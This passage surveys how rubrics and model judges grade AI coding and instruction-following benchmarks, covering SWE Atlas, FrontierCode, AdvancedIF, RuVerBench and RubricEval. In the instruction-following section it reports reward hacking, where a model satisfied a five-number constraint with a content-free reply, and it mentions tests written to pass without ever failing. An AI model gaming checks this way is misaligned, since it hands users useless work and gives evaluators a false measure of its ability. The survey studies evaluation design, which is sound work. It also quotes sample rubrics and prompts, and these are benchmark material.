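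The authors' help mattered partly because papers leave out details. When an author cleared up an ambiguity, the team put the explanation in an addendum, which the agent receives with the paper. This makes the rubric less likely to require a choice the agent couldn't have known about.

*Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), a position paper, argues that grading by closeness to one reference solution is fair only if the task leaves the agent no real choice. PaperBench comes fairly close to meeting this condition. A rubric can reasonably require 32 bins if the paper being replicated specifies 32 bins, but the same criterion would be arbitrary in most programming work.

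Starace and colleagues accept that other rubrics for the same papers would be equally valid. They don't expect the original authors' code to get full marks, because it is often incomplete or contains bugs. Competent work can score far below 100%. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for a doctorate in machine learning averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, counting only the best of three attempts at each paper.

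### Tests and criteria together in SWE Atlas

Everyday software work usually leaves more choices open. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, combines automatic checks with rubrics for 284 tasks in 18 open-source projects. The tasks cover answering questions about a code base, writing tests, and refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does). Professional software engineers wrote the tasks and the criteria.

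| | Questions | Writing tests | Refactoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 124 | 90 | 70 |
| Average number of criteria | 10.5 | 17.1 | 17.4 |
| Checks besides the rubric | None | The new tests pass on working code and fail on broken code, and the agent lists them accurately | Existing and hidden tests pass |
| Must-have criteria | All of them | The tests cover every case in the request | The new structure is in place, the old code is gone, and there are no serious faults |
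| Criteria that don't affect the result | None | Location and style of the tests | Updated documentation |

When a model has to answer a question, the rubric alone determines its grade. In one task, the model must explain why SimpleLogin, an email forwarding service, sometimes sends replies to the wrong user. The rubric requires evidence from the running program, including at least one message that matches no contact. GPT-5.4 set up the database, sent test messages and demonstrated the fault, but it never tried a message that matched no contact. It therefore failed the task, even though it had correctly explained how replies reached the wrong user.

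When the task is to write tests, an agent could satisfy a criterion with a test that mentions the right case but would never fail. The automatic check guards against this by replacing the function under test with one that does nothing. In one task, the replacement always returned 0. GPT-5.4 had written a test for a case where the correct result was also 0, so the test passed on the broken code. The rubric checks that the tests cover the cases the user asked for, since a set of tests can detect a missing function and still leave out half of those cases.

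The gap between what tests check and what rubric criteria check is largest for refactoring. One task, in the load-testing tool k6, was to replace two methods with a single new one and delete what was no longer needed. Claude Opus 4.7 did both. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the new method but left all the old code in place. Sonnet's solution failed a hidden test for an unrelated reason, but no test would have failed because of the leftover code.

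Raghavendra and colleagues ran eight models on the same simple agent software. On tests alone, every model would have passed 60% to 80% of the refactoring tasks, but they met all the must-have criteria about 15 to 40 percentage points less often. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, which have both since had successors, passed about 39% of the tasks when they had to satisfy both the tests and the criteria. For test writing, the gap was only 10 to 15 points, because the check with broken code is harder to pass than a project's existing tests.

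Part of the gap arises because small failure rates compound across criteria. An agent that met each of 15 must-have criteria 95% of the time, independently, would meet all 15 on fewer than half of its attempts. But the failures were concentrated in the criteria about restructuring and removing old code, and even the best models missed some of the places where the code needed to change. This fits METR's finding that maintainers would reject many patches that pass automated tests.

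### Criteria that reject correct solutions

A pass rate may also be low because the criteria are wrong. Rubric writers usually have a particular solution in mind and can easily turn one of its details into a requirement. A correct solution that does the same thing another way then fails.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* warned that the tests in the original SWE-bench were often too specific and could reject correct patches, and presented a cleaned-up version. Some faulty tests remained. For *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those, or about 16% of the whole set, had tests that rejected working solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of tasks in the newer SWE-bench Pro were broken. Causes included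 overly strict tests, vague or misleading instructions, and tests that let incomplete work through.

A criterion in ordinary language can allow more variation than a test. A test that calls a function by name fails if the agent chose another name, while a judge can accept a function that does the same job if the criterion's wording allows it.

In *RubricCraft*, Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026) call a criterion unfair if attempts that do what the task intended still fail it. They also describe incomplete rubrics, where attempts differ in an important way that no criterion covers, and uncheckable criteria, where the evidence doesn't settle the verdict.

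One example is a request to add a column of totals to one sheet of a workbook and leave the other sheets unchanged. One attempt uses formulas, and another pastes in the totals as fixed numbers, which won't update when someone edits the data. A rubric that only requires correct totals is incomplete because it gives both attempts the same score. A third attempt uses formulas but also restyles a heading on another sheet. Judges may disagree about whether this breaks the rule against modifying other sheets.

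These faults are hard to find by reading a rubric because they appear only when someone applies it to different attempts. A criterion that attempts fail may be unfair or just difficult to meet, so someone has to check whether each failure is the fault of the attempt or the criterion. Hasanbeig and colleagues tested their method on spreadsheets, but the reasoning applies equally to code.

For SWE Atlas, three experts independently reviewed every task, and the team removed any criterion that at least two of them considered invalid, over-prescriptive or ambiguous.

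Some of the published examples still look too narrow. One must-have criterion requires a test to check an exact count using assert.Equal, a function from a Go testing library. A judge who read the criterion literally would have to fail a test that used require.Equal, which makes the same comparison and comes from the same library. The task asks the agent to follow existing patterns, which partly justifies the criterion.

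In another example, a user asks how the monitoring tool Grafana handles alerts under heavy load, including what it works on first, what happens to canceled evaluations and whether results arrive out of order. One must-have criterion is that the answer describe how Grafana retries failed evaluations. The user didn't ask about retries, so an answer could cover the whole question and still fail this criterion.

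The instructions to the SWE Atlas judge reduce this problem by not requiring an answer to match examples that follow a phrase like "such as" in a criterion. For example, if a criterion asks the agent to move some code into a shared package "such as" one at a particular location, a package elsewhere would also count. Rubric writers can then describe their own solution to help the judge without requiring every agent to copy it.

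Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, go further and test each rubric before using it. Their benchmark, from the coding-agent company Cognition, has 150 tasks written by people who maintain the projects involved. Each task's author writes a valid solution that differs from the original one. If that solution fails the rubric, the rubric is too rigid. The author also tries to pass with bad work, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might, and then writes four solutions of different quality to check whether their scores differ accordingly. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task.

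This procedure tests the rubric against only a few alternatives that one person thought of, so the rubric can still misgrade an unexpected solution. It also doesn't determine which alternatives should count as valid. One FrontierCode task asks for a helper function that prints warnings and must be used for every warning in the code base. A must-have criterion requires the whole message of a multi-line warning to go through the helper, but Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through it and printed the rest directly.

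Both versions print the same text in the same place, so the criterion rejects a solution that behaves correctly. Lu and colleagues defend it because someone may later change where the helper sends its output, and any lines printed without the helper would then go somewhere else. That seems a good reason, since FrontierCode is meant to measure whether a maintainer would accept the code, and maintainers have to deal with future changes. It is much harder to think of a similar reason for requiring assert.Equal. A maintainability criterion may reject code that works today, but whoever writes it should be able to name the problem that code would cause later.

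Rubric writers can also avoid the problem by describing the outcome they want. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) requires the agent that writes its rubrics to do this, and to use only criteria that any correct implementation can meet. Heiner and colleagues illustrate the approach with an invented task. A company receives automatic messages from its partners' systems, and the user wants the program to confirm receipt of every message, even one it fails to process, so that the partners stop resending it. Following the request literally could permanently lose the messages that weren't processed.

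The criterion accepts any solution that keeps failed messages from being lost. The agent can save each message before confirming it, queue failed messages for retry, or refuse to confirm them. The criterion also accepts doing exactly what the user asked, as long as the agent warns that messages may be lost. A note for the judge lists some acceptable designs and instructs it to grade the outcome, whichever approach the agent takes.

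Criteria like this are harder for the judge to apply. It could check for a particular database table just by searching the code, but to decide whether a failed message could be lost, it has to understand the design and follow what happens when something goes wrong. Starace and colleagues expect that rubrics will need less detail as judges become more reliable, which would also give rubric writers fewer chances to prescribe a solution.

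## How instruction-following rubrics are written

In tests of instruction following, the prompt states most of what a good answer must do. The physicians who wrote HealthBench's criteria, by contrast, had to know that a bleeding patient with falling blood pressure needs an emergency team, which the user hadn't mentioned. If a user asks for five to eight hikes ordered from shortest to longest, a rubric writer can take most of the criteria from the request. The writer mainly has to break the request into parts that a grader can check separately. This is harder when the request is vague, leaves something unsaid or contradicts an earlier instruction.

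### Constraints a program can check

The early benchmark IFEval uses only instructions that a short program can check, so scoring requires no judgment. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) chose 25 types of instruction, such as a minimum number of words, a forbidden keyword or an answer without commas. They made the 541 prompts by appending one to three of these instructions to a simple request. They used a model to find combinations that made no sense, such as five paragraphs in under 20 words, and to rephrase the rest. Then they edited every prompt by hand.

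Even these checks can misjudge an answer. If a user wants an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the sentence in bold, a program that checks for that exact ending fails the answer because of the formatting marks. IFEval therefore also has a loose score, which accepts an answer if any of eight versions of it passes, including versions without the formatting marks or the first line. The loose score can wrongly pass an answer, such as one that is slightly too long until its first line is removed.

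In 2023, GPT-4 followed every instruction in 77% of IFEval's prompts, and models soon reached about 90%. IFBench (2025) uses 300 prompts and 58 new constraint types to test whether models had learned to follow constraints in general or only IFEval's 25 types. In *STAIF* (2026), the loose scores of five models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, range from 87% to 91% on IFEval and from 36% to 50% on IFBench. The drop suggests that models had adapted to the older types, but some of the new types, such as placing a keyword at an exact position, are also harder.

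Programs can check only part of what people ask for. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes a request for an invitation to a four-year-old's dragon-themed birthday party. A program can check whether the invitation stays within the user's limit of five exclamation points, but not whether it sounds like a friendly dragon or whether the answer to the closing riddle tells guests how to reply.

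IFEval and IFBench also don't check whether the model did what the user wanted. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes an IFBench prompt that requires exactly five numbers in the answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and passed. Without the constraint, it had given a full explanation. Three model judges rated the explanation 9.3 out of 10 on average and the five-number reply 2.0. Among the leading models in the study, those that satisfied more constraints tended to give worse answers. Yoon and colleagues note that Artificial Analysis, a widely cited testing company, measures instruction following by IFBench's constraint score alone.

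### Yes/no questions and criteria that depend on one another

The five-number reply would fail a question about content, such as whether the answer explains what the user asked about. InFoBench (2024) includes such questions. It breaks 500 instructions into 2,250 yes/no requirements for a model to judge, according to *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026).

A plain list of questions treats the requirements as independent, and often they aren't. ComplexBench (2024) has 1,150 instructions written by people, with about four constraints each, combined through structures such as chains and selections. In a chain, one step uses the result of another, as when a user wants a summary of an article and then a French translation of the summary. The rubric writer has to decide whether a good translation of a bad summary should pass. In a selection, a condition determines which instruction applies,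 as when a model has to apologize to customers who complain and thank the others. The criterion "apologizes to the customer" would fail a correct reply to a satisfied customer, so it has to include the condition. These structures are also hard to judge. Most of the judges that Pan and colleagues tested on hard cases had their lowest macro F1 on such instructions.

MultiChallenge (2025) uses 273 conversations, each with its own rubric, to test for failures such as forgetting an instruction from an earlier turn. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 89.9% on IFEval and 37.4% on MultiChallenge.

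### AdvancedIF

Meta built AdvancedIF with annotators from Surge AI, the data company behind *sudo L7*. AdvancedIF has 1,645 dialogues in three categories. One category concerns the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message.

| Category | Dialogues | Average turns | Average criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex request in a single message | 402 | 1.0 | 7.4 |
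| Instructions carried over from earlier turns | 736 | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| Instructions in a system prompt | 507 | 11.2 | 9.8 |

For the longer dialogues, an annotator chatted with a model and then wrote a final message with instructions. The same annotator wrote a rubric of up to 20 criteria for the model's last answer, and other people reviewed the rubric over several rounds.

Having one person write both the prompt and the criteria helps when the wording is ambiguous. In another request that He and colleagues print, a kindergarten teacher asks for up to five jokes that mention "the numbers 1-10". This could mean that every joke must include a number in that range, or that the jokes together must cover all ten. The person who wrote the request knows which she meant. But she may write a criterion for that meaning even when a careful reader could have understood something else, and the model receives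 only her words. The reviewers are there to catch such criteria.

### The hiking-trail rubric

He and colleagues show a complete rubric with an annotator's verdicts on one answer. It comes from data they collected to train a judge of their own, but it has the same form as the rubrics in the benchmark. Slightly reworded, it is:

| Criterion | Annotator's reason | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends 5–8 hikes in the Ozarks | There are eight | met |
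| Gives each hike a section, with the trail's name in a bold, italic and underlined header | Headers are only bold | not met |
| Follows each header with 1–3 brief paragraphs | There are two per hike | met |
| Orders the hikes by average completion time, shortest first | Order is correct | met |
| Gives the time at the end of each section | All hikes include a time | met |
| Writes times in the form "Xhrs Xmins" | All times do | met |
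| Replaces the sections on the Bell Mountain Wilderness Loop and Devil's Den Trail from the previous turn with other trails | Both are replaced | met |

AdvancedIF passes an answer only if it meets every criterion, so this answer would fail because it meets only six of the seven. A reader can reconstruct nearly the whole request from the rubric. Only the last criterion depends on the earlier conversation.

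The header criterion combines three kinds of formatting. Splitting it wouldn't change the result here, since the answer would fail either way. With partial credit, however, three separate criteria would triple the weight of a styling detail. For a similar reason, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, advise splitting criteria only down to the smallest unit that is still meaningful.

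In explaining the fifth verdict, the annotator confirms that every hike has a time but not that the time comes at the end of the section. The explanation therefore doesn't establish the verdict, though it may well be right.

No criterion checks whether the hiking times are accurate, because He and colleagues avoided prompts that also test other abilities, such as factual accuracy. An answer listing eight invented Ozark trails could pass if the judge didn't detect that they were invented. AdvancedIF checks much more of the request than IFBench does, but an answer can still score highly without being useful.

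### What selecting for failure does to the scores

He et al. kept a prompt only if the model's final answer failed to follow the instructions. This keeps the benchmark difficult, but because it removes the requests that the model handled well, a score of 75% doesn't mean that a model handles 75% of ordinary requests correctly.

The filter also disadvantages the model the annotators chatted with, which the paper doesn't name, and any model with the same weaknesses. Part of this effect is luck, since a model that fails a prompt once may pass it on a second try.

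Selecting prompts that a model fails also concentrates mistakes in the rubrics, as with HealthBench Hard. Suppose 2% of the draft prompts have a faulty criterion that no answer can meet, and the model fails 20% of the others. About 9% of the selected prompts are then faulty. Review can remove some of these, but it has to catch a larger share of errors than in an unfiltered set to reach the same error rate.

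Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexIF*, filtered in the opposite direction. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write new tasks and criteria modeled on 517 of AdvancedIF's prompts, and kept a task only if at least one of up to eight answers by the same model met every criterion. This ensures that every task can be solved, but it favors the model that wrote and solved them. Claude Opus 4.6 came first of 14 models, with 76.5%. It also led when GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B were the judges, so generous self-grading alone does not explain its lead.

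### Scores at launch and in 2026

For the launch of AdvancedIF in 2025, He and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge. The table gives the percentage of answers that met every criterion, with the models' reasoning turned on where possible:

| Model | Single message | Carried over | System prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.9 | 73.9 | 72.8 | 77.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4 | 73.3 | 67.3 | 74.7 |
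| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.5 | 67.1 | 59.5 | 68.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75.9 | 61.8 | 53.8 | 63.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.1 | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.9 |

The system-prompt scores are low partly because those rubrics have more criteria. Assuming that every rubric has the average number of criteria for its category and that criteria fail independently, GPT-5 met about 98% of the criteria for single messages, 97% for system prompts and 95% for carried-over instructions. By this rough calculation, individual carried-over instructions are the hardest to follow.

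Surge AI has since written that leading models have largely mastered the simple, independent and explicit constraints that make up AdvancedIF. It gave no scores and made the claim while presenting its own harder benchmark, ComplexConstraints. The June 2026 paper on ComplexConstraints still reports scores of about 75% on AdvancedIF for the best models. The claim is plausible given how much models have improved, but the launch scores don't support it.

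Several newer benchmarks have published scores for models of 2026:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Criteria per task | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ComplexConstraints (June) | 75 | 10–40 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 40.4% of tasks passed |
| LIFT-Bench (October) | 784 | up to 80 | Kimi K3, average score of 0.90 out of 1 |
| ComplexIF, judged criteria (November) | 1,471 | 1–20 | Claude Opus 4.6, 76.5% of tasks passed |
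| ComplexIF, program-checked constraints (November) | 1,245 | 1–3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 48.4% of tasks passed |

These results can't be used to rank the benchmarks by difficulty, because LIFT-Bench gives partial credit while the others require an answer to meet every criterion. Longer rubrics are also harder to pass in full, as in SWE Atlas, and ComplexConstraints has about 21 criteria per task, nearly three times AdvancedIF's average. ComplexConstraints has only 75 tasks, so the differences among its top seven models, which scored between 33.6% and 40.4%, are probably too small to mean much. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 now have successors.

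Keeping a persona, such as a tour guide's, is harder to grade than putting a word at a certain position, but apparently much easier for models to do. On average, models met 90.6% of the criteria in the judged half of ComplexIF, which include keeping a persona, but only 37.5% of the program-checked constraints, which came from IFBench.

### Instructions carried over many turns

AdvancedIF grades only the last answer, so the rubric writer has to decide which instructions from earlier in the conversation still apply. A user may have replaced one, limited another to a single draft, or changed the subject. Mehta and colleagues mention a karaoke playlist for which the user had, several turns earlier, excluded songs unsuitable for families. The rubric has to include this rule even though the final message doesn't repeat it.

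Graders can't judge criteria about the whole conversation from the last answer alone, so Xu and colleagues had to delete 462 criteria about particular earlier turns or every turn at once.

Xu and colleagues found that in conversations of four to ten turns, models followed constraints from the opening message as often as those from just before the final answer, so forgetting doesn't seem to be the main difficulty at that length. They cite another benchmark, SEQUOR, in which accuracy fell over 50 turns. Constraints in ComplexIF stay in force once the user has stated them, but AdvancedIF also includes cases where the user edits several versions of a text and refers back to earlier ones. Its low scores for carried-over instructions may therefore come from models misjudging what still applies, something the rubric writer also has to work out.

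### Implied requirements

A competent assistant also meets requirements that the user implies but doesn't state. In Surge AI's example, a restaurant manager needs a work schedule and mentions that some employees observe religious dietary rules. The assistant should infer that those employees can't prepare pork. ComplexConstraints includes such requirements and labels each criterion as explicit or implicit.

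Taking a request literally can also produce the wrong criteria. Mehta and colleagues describe a user who asks for help improving their Spanish in a message that also fluently summarizes an economics article in Spanish. A rubric based on the request alone might reward a list of beginner's vocabulary. In ComplexConstraints, rubric writers therefore read several model answers and restate in their own words what the user wants and why before they write the criteria.

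Rubric writers can't settle disputes about implied requirements by checking the prompt. Two people can usually agree on whether a user asked for five to eight hikes, but they may disagree about what an advanced learner of Spanish needs. The rubric writer must then decide what a good answer contains, as the physicians did. An implicit criterion is easiest to defend when the prompt contains the facts that support it, as with the dietary rules.

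### Conflicts between the system prompt and the user

Instructions can conflict, as when a company's system prompt tells a model to answer only in English and a user asks for a reply in French. No answer could meet a rubric that included both instructions as criteria, so the rubric's writer has to decide which takes priority and drop or reverse the criterion for the other. Developers' instructions usually take priority over users', and IHEval (2025), a benchmark that Xu and colleagues cite, tests whether models follow this order.

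Many benchmarks avoid conflicting instructions. Zhou and colleagues removed contradictory prompts from IFEval, and the simulated users in ComplexIF's program-checked half never ask for a format, so they can't contradict a constraint. This makes the rubrics easier to write and the verdicts easier to defend, but a high score on these tests is little evidence of what a model does when a user wants something the developer has forbidden.

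### Vague demands about tone

Zhou and colleagues left out instructions such as "write with a funny tone" because there is no clear standard for following them. AdvancedIF includes instructions about tone, character and audience, and a judge decides whether the response followed them. A rubric writer who wants more consistent verdicts can replace "funny" with something specific, such as "includes at least one pun". Graders will agree more often, but they will pass dull answers that contain a pun and fail funny ones that don't.

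A better approach is to keep the demand and define its terms. For ComplexConstraints, the writer of each criterion grades an answer by hand and checks whether a model judge agrees. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge wrongly counted "his heart" as alliteration. The writer then defined alliteration in the criterion as repeating the stressed consonant sounds at the start of words, and the judge graded the poem correctly. The writers also edit each answer so that the correct verdict changes, and check that the judge's verdict changes with it. The method suits alliteration better than humor, because humor has no definition to check the judge and the writer against, and their agreement about a joke may reflect only similar preferences.

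## How graders and model judges decide whether a criterion is met

Most benchmarks use a model judge to decide whether each criterion is met. The judge's performance depends a good deal on how long the answer is and how many criteria it has to judge at once.

### One judging call

Peng and colleagues published the prompts for RuVerBench, their benchmark for testing model judges. To grade a research report, the judge receives the user's question, the whole report and one criterion. It must answer "yes" if the report expresses the criterion's content, in any wording, and "no" if the report covers only part of it. The judge adds a short justification after its answer, and a program records the first word as the verdict.

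For the fever rubric in the first section, one call would contain the parent's question, the chatbot's answer and the criterion "Lists warning signs that call for a doctor", but not the other three criteria or the number of points this one carries. The judge should reply "no" and explain that the answer lists no warning signs.

A judge grading a coding session receives the trajectory, the full record of the agent's messages, tool calls and results. It writes its reason before its verdict of "success" or "fail". This order matters if the judge doesn't reason before it replies, because a reason written after the verdict can't change it. When a program could not extract a verdict from a reply, Peng and colleagues assigned one at random, so a judge that ignores the required format loses accuracy.

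In other benchmarks, the judge sees more. The PaperBench judge, built by Starace and colleagues, also sees the research paper, clarifications from the paper's author, and the criteria above and beside the one it is grading in the rubric. If a submission is too long for the judge to read at once, the judge ranks the files by relevance to the criterion, using only their names, and then reads up to ten of them. It could therefore miss relevant code in a file with an uninformative name. A second model converts the judge's written assessment into a 0 or a 1.

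In AdvancedIF (He et al.), the judge receives the whole conversation and all the criteria in a single call. It returns a yes or no for each criterion and another for the answer as a whole.

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge only the answer and one criterion, and the judge replies with a single word. This works only if the judge can apply every criterion without seeing the question. It can check "advises against aspirin" this way, but not "answers the user's second question".

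### How people make the reference labels

RuVerBench has 2,458 pairs of an answer and a criterion, 1,615 from research reports and 843 from coding sessions. To label them, Peng and colleagues tested several professional teams on a pilot set and hired the most accurate one for each type of material. They went over the pilot errors with these teams and clarified the guidelines. A separate internal group also labeled every pair. Neither group saw the other's labels or any judge's verdicts.

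The guidelines settle questions that a grader would otherwise have to decide alone:

- A criterion counts as met only if there is positive evidence for it. Finding no violation is not enough.
- A stated intention is not an action. If an agent writes that it will run the tests, the grader has to find the tool call and check its result.
- Different wording is acceptable, but a missing number, condition or step is not.
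- If a criterion is ambiguous, the grader flags it instead of guessing.

The two groups disagreed on about 235 pairs. For each pair, the researchers reviewed the answer and the criterion and chose the final label. They estimated the labor cost at about $24,500, or roughly $10 per label.

The model judges received shorter instructions than the human graders did. For example, the judges' coding prompt has no rule about stated intentions. Some of the judges' apparent errors may therefore result from rules missing from their prompts.

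### RuVerBench's results

Peng and colleagues tested 18 models on RuVerBench. The table shows the balanced accuracy of some of them, averaged over four categories of criteria in each domain. The last row shows how well the two groups of people matched the final labels, on average.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
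| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| People | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best model judge tested matches people on research reports and comes within about a point of them on coding sessions. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since those tests.

The comparison somewhat favors the human graders, because the final labels came from their own work. When both groups gave the same verdict, it became the final label, so if both were wrong, a model judge that gave the right answer was marked wrong and the human graders were not. The human average also combines very different scores on coding, 94.8 for the hired team and 86.2 for the internal group.

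RuVerBench leaves out criteria that are ambiguous, depend on missing information or combine several independent conditions. Many rubrics in use still contain such criteria, and both people and model judges would probably do worse on them.

The coding scores are also less certain than they look, because half of the balanced accuracy depends on only 145 of the 843 criteria, those that were not met. A gap of two or three points between coding judges may well be due to chance.

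Coding sessions are about seven times as long as the research reports, and the evidence in them is more scattered. An agent may try something, fail, undo it and repair it 50 messages later. Judges had particular trouble with criteria about tool use. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72% on these, compared with between 86% and 88% on the other three coding categories. For research reports, format was the easiest category, and criteria about reasoning and facts were harder. GPT-5.4 scored 95% on format and 86% on reasoning.

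### Typical errors

Peng and colleagues read through leading models' wrong verdicts and found two main types of error. A judge may accept partial evidence as meeting the whole criterion, or it may add a requirement that the criterion doesn't contain. With the fever rubric, a judge would make the first error if it accepted "see a doctor if you are worried" as a list of warning signs. It would make the second if it rejected a good list for not explaining each sign.

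The errors a judge tends to make depend on the model and the material. On coding sessions, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional steps as required, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 was more lenient and, like Gemini, accepted near matches, while Claude was strict about facts and formatting.

These three models made largely different mistakes, which overlapped on average by only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding sessions. The overlap would be larger if some criteria were too hard for any judge. A second judge from another company can therefore catch many of the first one's errors, though someone then has to decide which judge is right.

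### RubricEval and its labels

Pan and colleagues built RubricEval to test judges on instruction following. Judges must predict 3,486 verdicts on criteria from six existing benchmarks, with 64% of them from AdvancedIF. The answers come from nine open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters. The researchers consider these models' own failures more realistic than failures planted for the test, but the strongest models may fail in subtler ways.

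Models made most of the labels, in three stages:

1. Four judges each graded the full list of criteria for an answer in one call. They were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers discarded every criterion on which all four agreed.
2. The same four judges graded each remaining criterion in a separate call and gave reasons. If they now agreed, their verdict became the label, and the case went into the easy subset, which has 2,034 cases.
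3. If they still disagreed, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read their reasons and each gave a verdict. If these two agreed, the case went into the hard subset, which has 1,452 cases. The researchers discarded the rest.

About one in six of the original 20,685 criteria remained. The four judges at first disagreed on every case in the benchmark, including the easy ones. A judge's error rate on ordinary criteria would therefore be lower than the benchmark scores suggest.

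To choose this procedure, Pan and colleagues had two people label 253 disputed cases, then doubled the set by having GPT-4.1 edit each answer so that the correct verdict changed. When the four judges agreed on a case, they were right 96.6% of the time. When they disagreed, a majority vote did worst, at 69.5% accuracy, compared with 79.9% for o3 alone and 85.4% for the two-model arbitration. Disagreement among judges is therefore a useful sign that a person should look at the case.

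The researchers then had two people label 160 random cases from the finished benchmark. Their verdicts matched the benchmark's labels 85.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.70. This was lower than the roughly 92% expected from the development set figures, but half of that set consisted of answers edited to have a clear verdict.

If the people were right in all 24 disagreements, a perfect judge would match only about 85% of the labels. RubricEval can distinguish poor judges from good ones, but it is of little use for comparing the best.

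### RubricEval's results

The table shows balanced accuracy on the two subsets. The researchers ran only some of the models on both.

| Judge | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | – | 84.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 83.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.6 | 75.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 73.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | – | 72.3 |
| o3-mini | 87.2 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9 | 63.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | – | 63.1 |
| GPT-4o | 84.4 | 56.0 |
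| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.2 | – |

GPT-4o, the judge in many instruction-following benchmarks, did little better than chance on the hard subset. Pan and colleagues conclude that judging single criteria is "far from solved".

A hard label exists only where o3 agreed with it, which gives o3 an advantage on the hard scores. This advantage is not decisive, since DeepSeek-R1 had the same role in making the labels and scored 11 points lower than o3, and Gemini 3 Pro came close to o3 without helping to make them.

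The four judges from the first two stages have the opposite problem. They were split on every hard case, so at least one of them contradicts the label each time, and their average accuracy on these cases can't exceed 75%. The low scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 therefore partly reflect how the researchers selected the cases. This doesn't explain GPT-4o's score, because GPT-4o had no part in the labeling.

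All four judges whose results the researchers broke down by criterion type had trouble with some of the same types, including persona and format. It is often unclear what would count as a failure to keep to a persona. The trouble with format is more surprising, because a program can often check it exactly. Other weaknesses were limited to one model. When judging whether items were in the right order, GPT-4o was right 61% of the time, compared with 95% for GPT-OSS-120B.

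### One criterion per call or the whole list

A judge that receives the whole rubric at once has to read the answer only once, which saves money. Pan and colleagues measured what this costs in accuracy. They ran two judges both ways on a sample of RubricEval and had them reason before each verdict:

| Cases | Judge | One criterion per call | Whole list |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | GPT-4.1 | 82.2 | 70.4 |
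| All | Qwen2.5-32B | 77.4 | 69.9 |
| Easy | GPT-4.1 | 95.7 | 79.8 |
| Easy | Qwen2.5-32B | 88.0 | 77.2 |
| Hard | GPT-4.1 | 63.2 | 59.0 |
| Hard | Qwen2.5-32B | 62.8 | 57.6 |

A judge that checks many criteria in one call may be more likely to overlook one, and using a separate call for each criterion may keep the decisions from interfering with each other.

The true benefit of judging one criterion per call is probably smaller than 12 points. The easy labels are verdicts that GPT-4.1 and three other models gave using this method, so GPT-4.1's 95.7% largely measures its agreement with itself. The benchmark also leaves out every criterion on which the whole-list method produced a unanimous verdict. Qwen2.5-32B, which was not used to produce the labels, gained 11 points on the easy cases, so some of the benefit is likely real.

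On the hard cases, judging each criterion in a separate call raised the judges' scores by four or five points, but not for every type of instruction. For criteria from system prompts, both judges did better with the whole list in one call. GPT-4.1 scored 67% with the whole list and 63% with separate calls.

Using human labels in RuVerBench, Peng and colleagues tested how judges perform when one call contains several criteria. The effects were small and mixed for research reports. For coding sessions, every judge they tested lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria, often by more than 10 points. A judge can probably check several criteria against a 7,000-token report at once, whereas each criterion in a coding session may require a separate search through dozens of messages.

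In PaperBench, Starace and colleagues tried to save money by having the judge grade whole branches of the rubric at once, with a score between 0 and 1 for each. This cut the cost by a factor of ten and barely changed the total score for one submission, but it worked badly in some cases.

Judging each criterion in a separate call does not always help. In Pathak and colleagues' study of student programs, a judge that saw one criterion at a time gave far lower marks than the human graders did.

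One possible explanation is that the studies measured different things. Pathak and colleagues measured how much too high or too low the marks were, while balanced accuracy counts both kinds of error equally. A judge that was too lenient can become both stricter and more accurate. However, separate calls don't seem to make judges stricter in general. When Pan and colleagues had three judges grade the same answers, separate calls with reasoning raised the lowest of the three scores and reduced the highest.

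The criteria probably matter more, because some depend on one another. An answer can meet a criterion such as "recommends five to eight hikes" whatever else it gets wrong, but the steps of a program are connected. If a student sets up a list incorrectly and then fills it sensibly, a human marker may give credit for the second step because the mistake was in the first. A model judge that sees only the second step may reject it because the code doesn't work.

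Model age is a weak explanation, because GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-32B are about as old as the models that graded the student programs.

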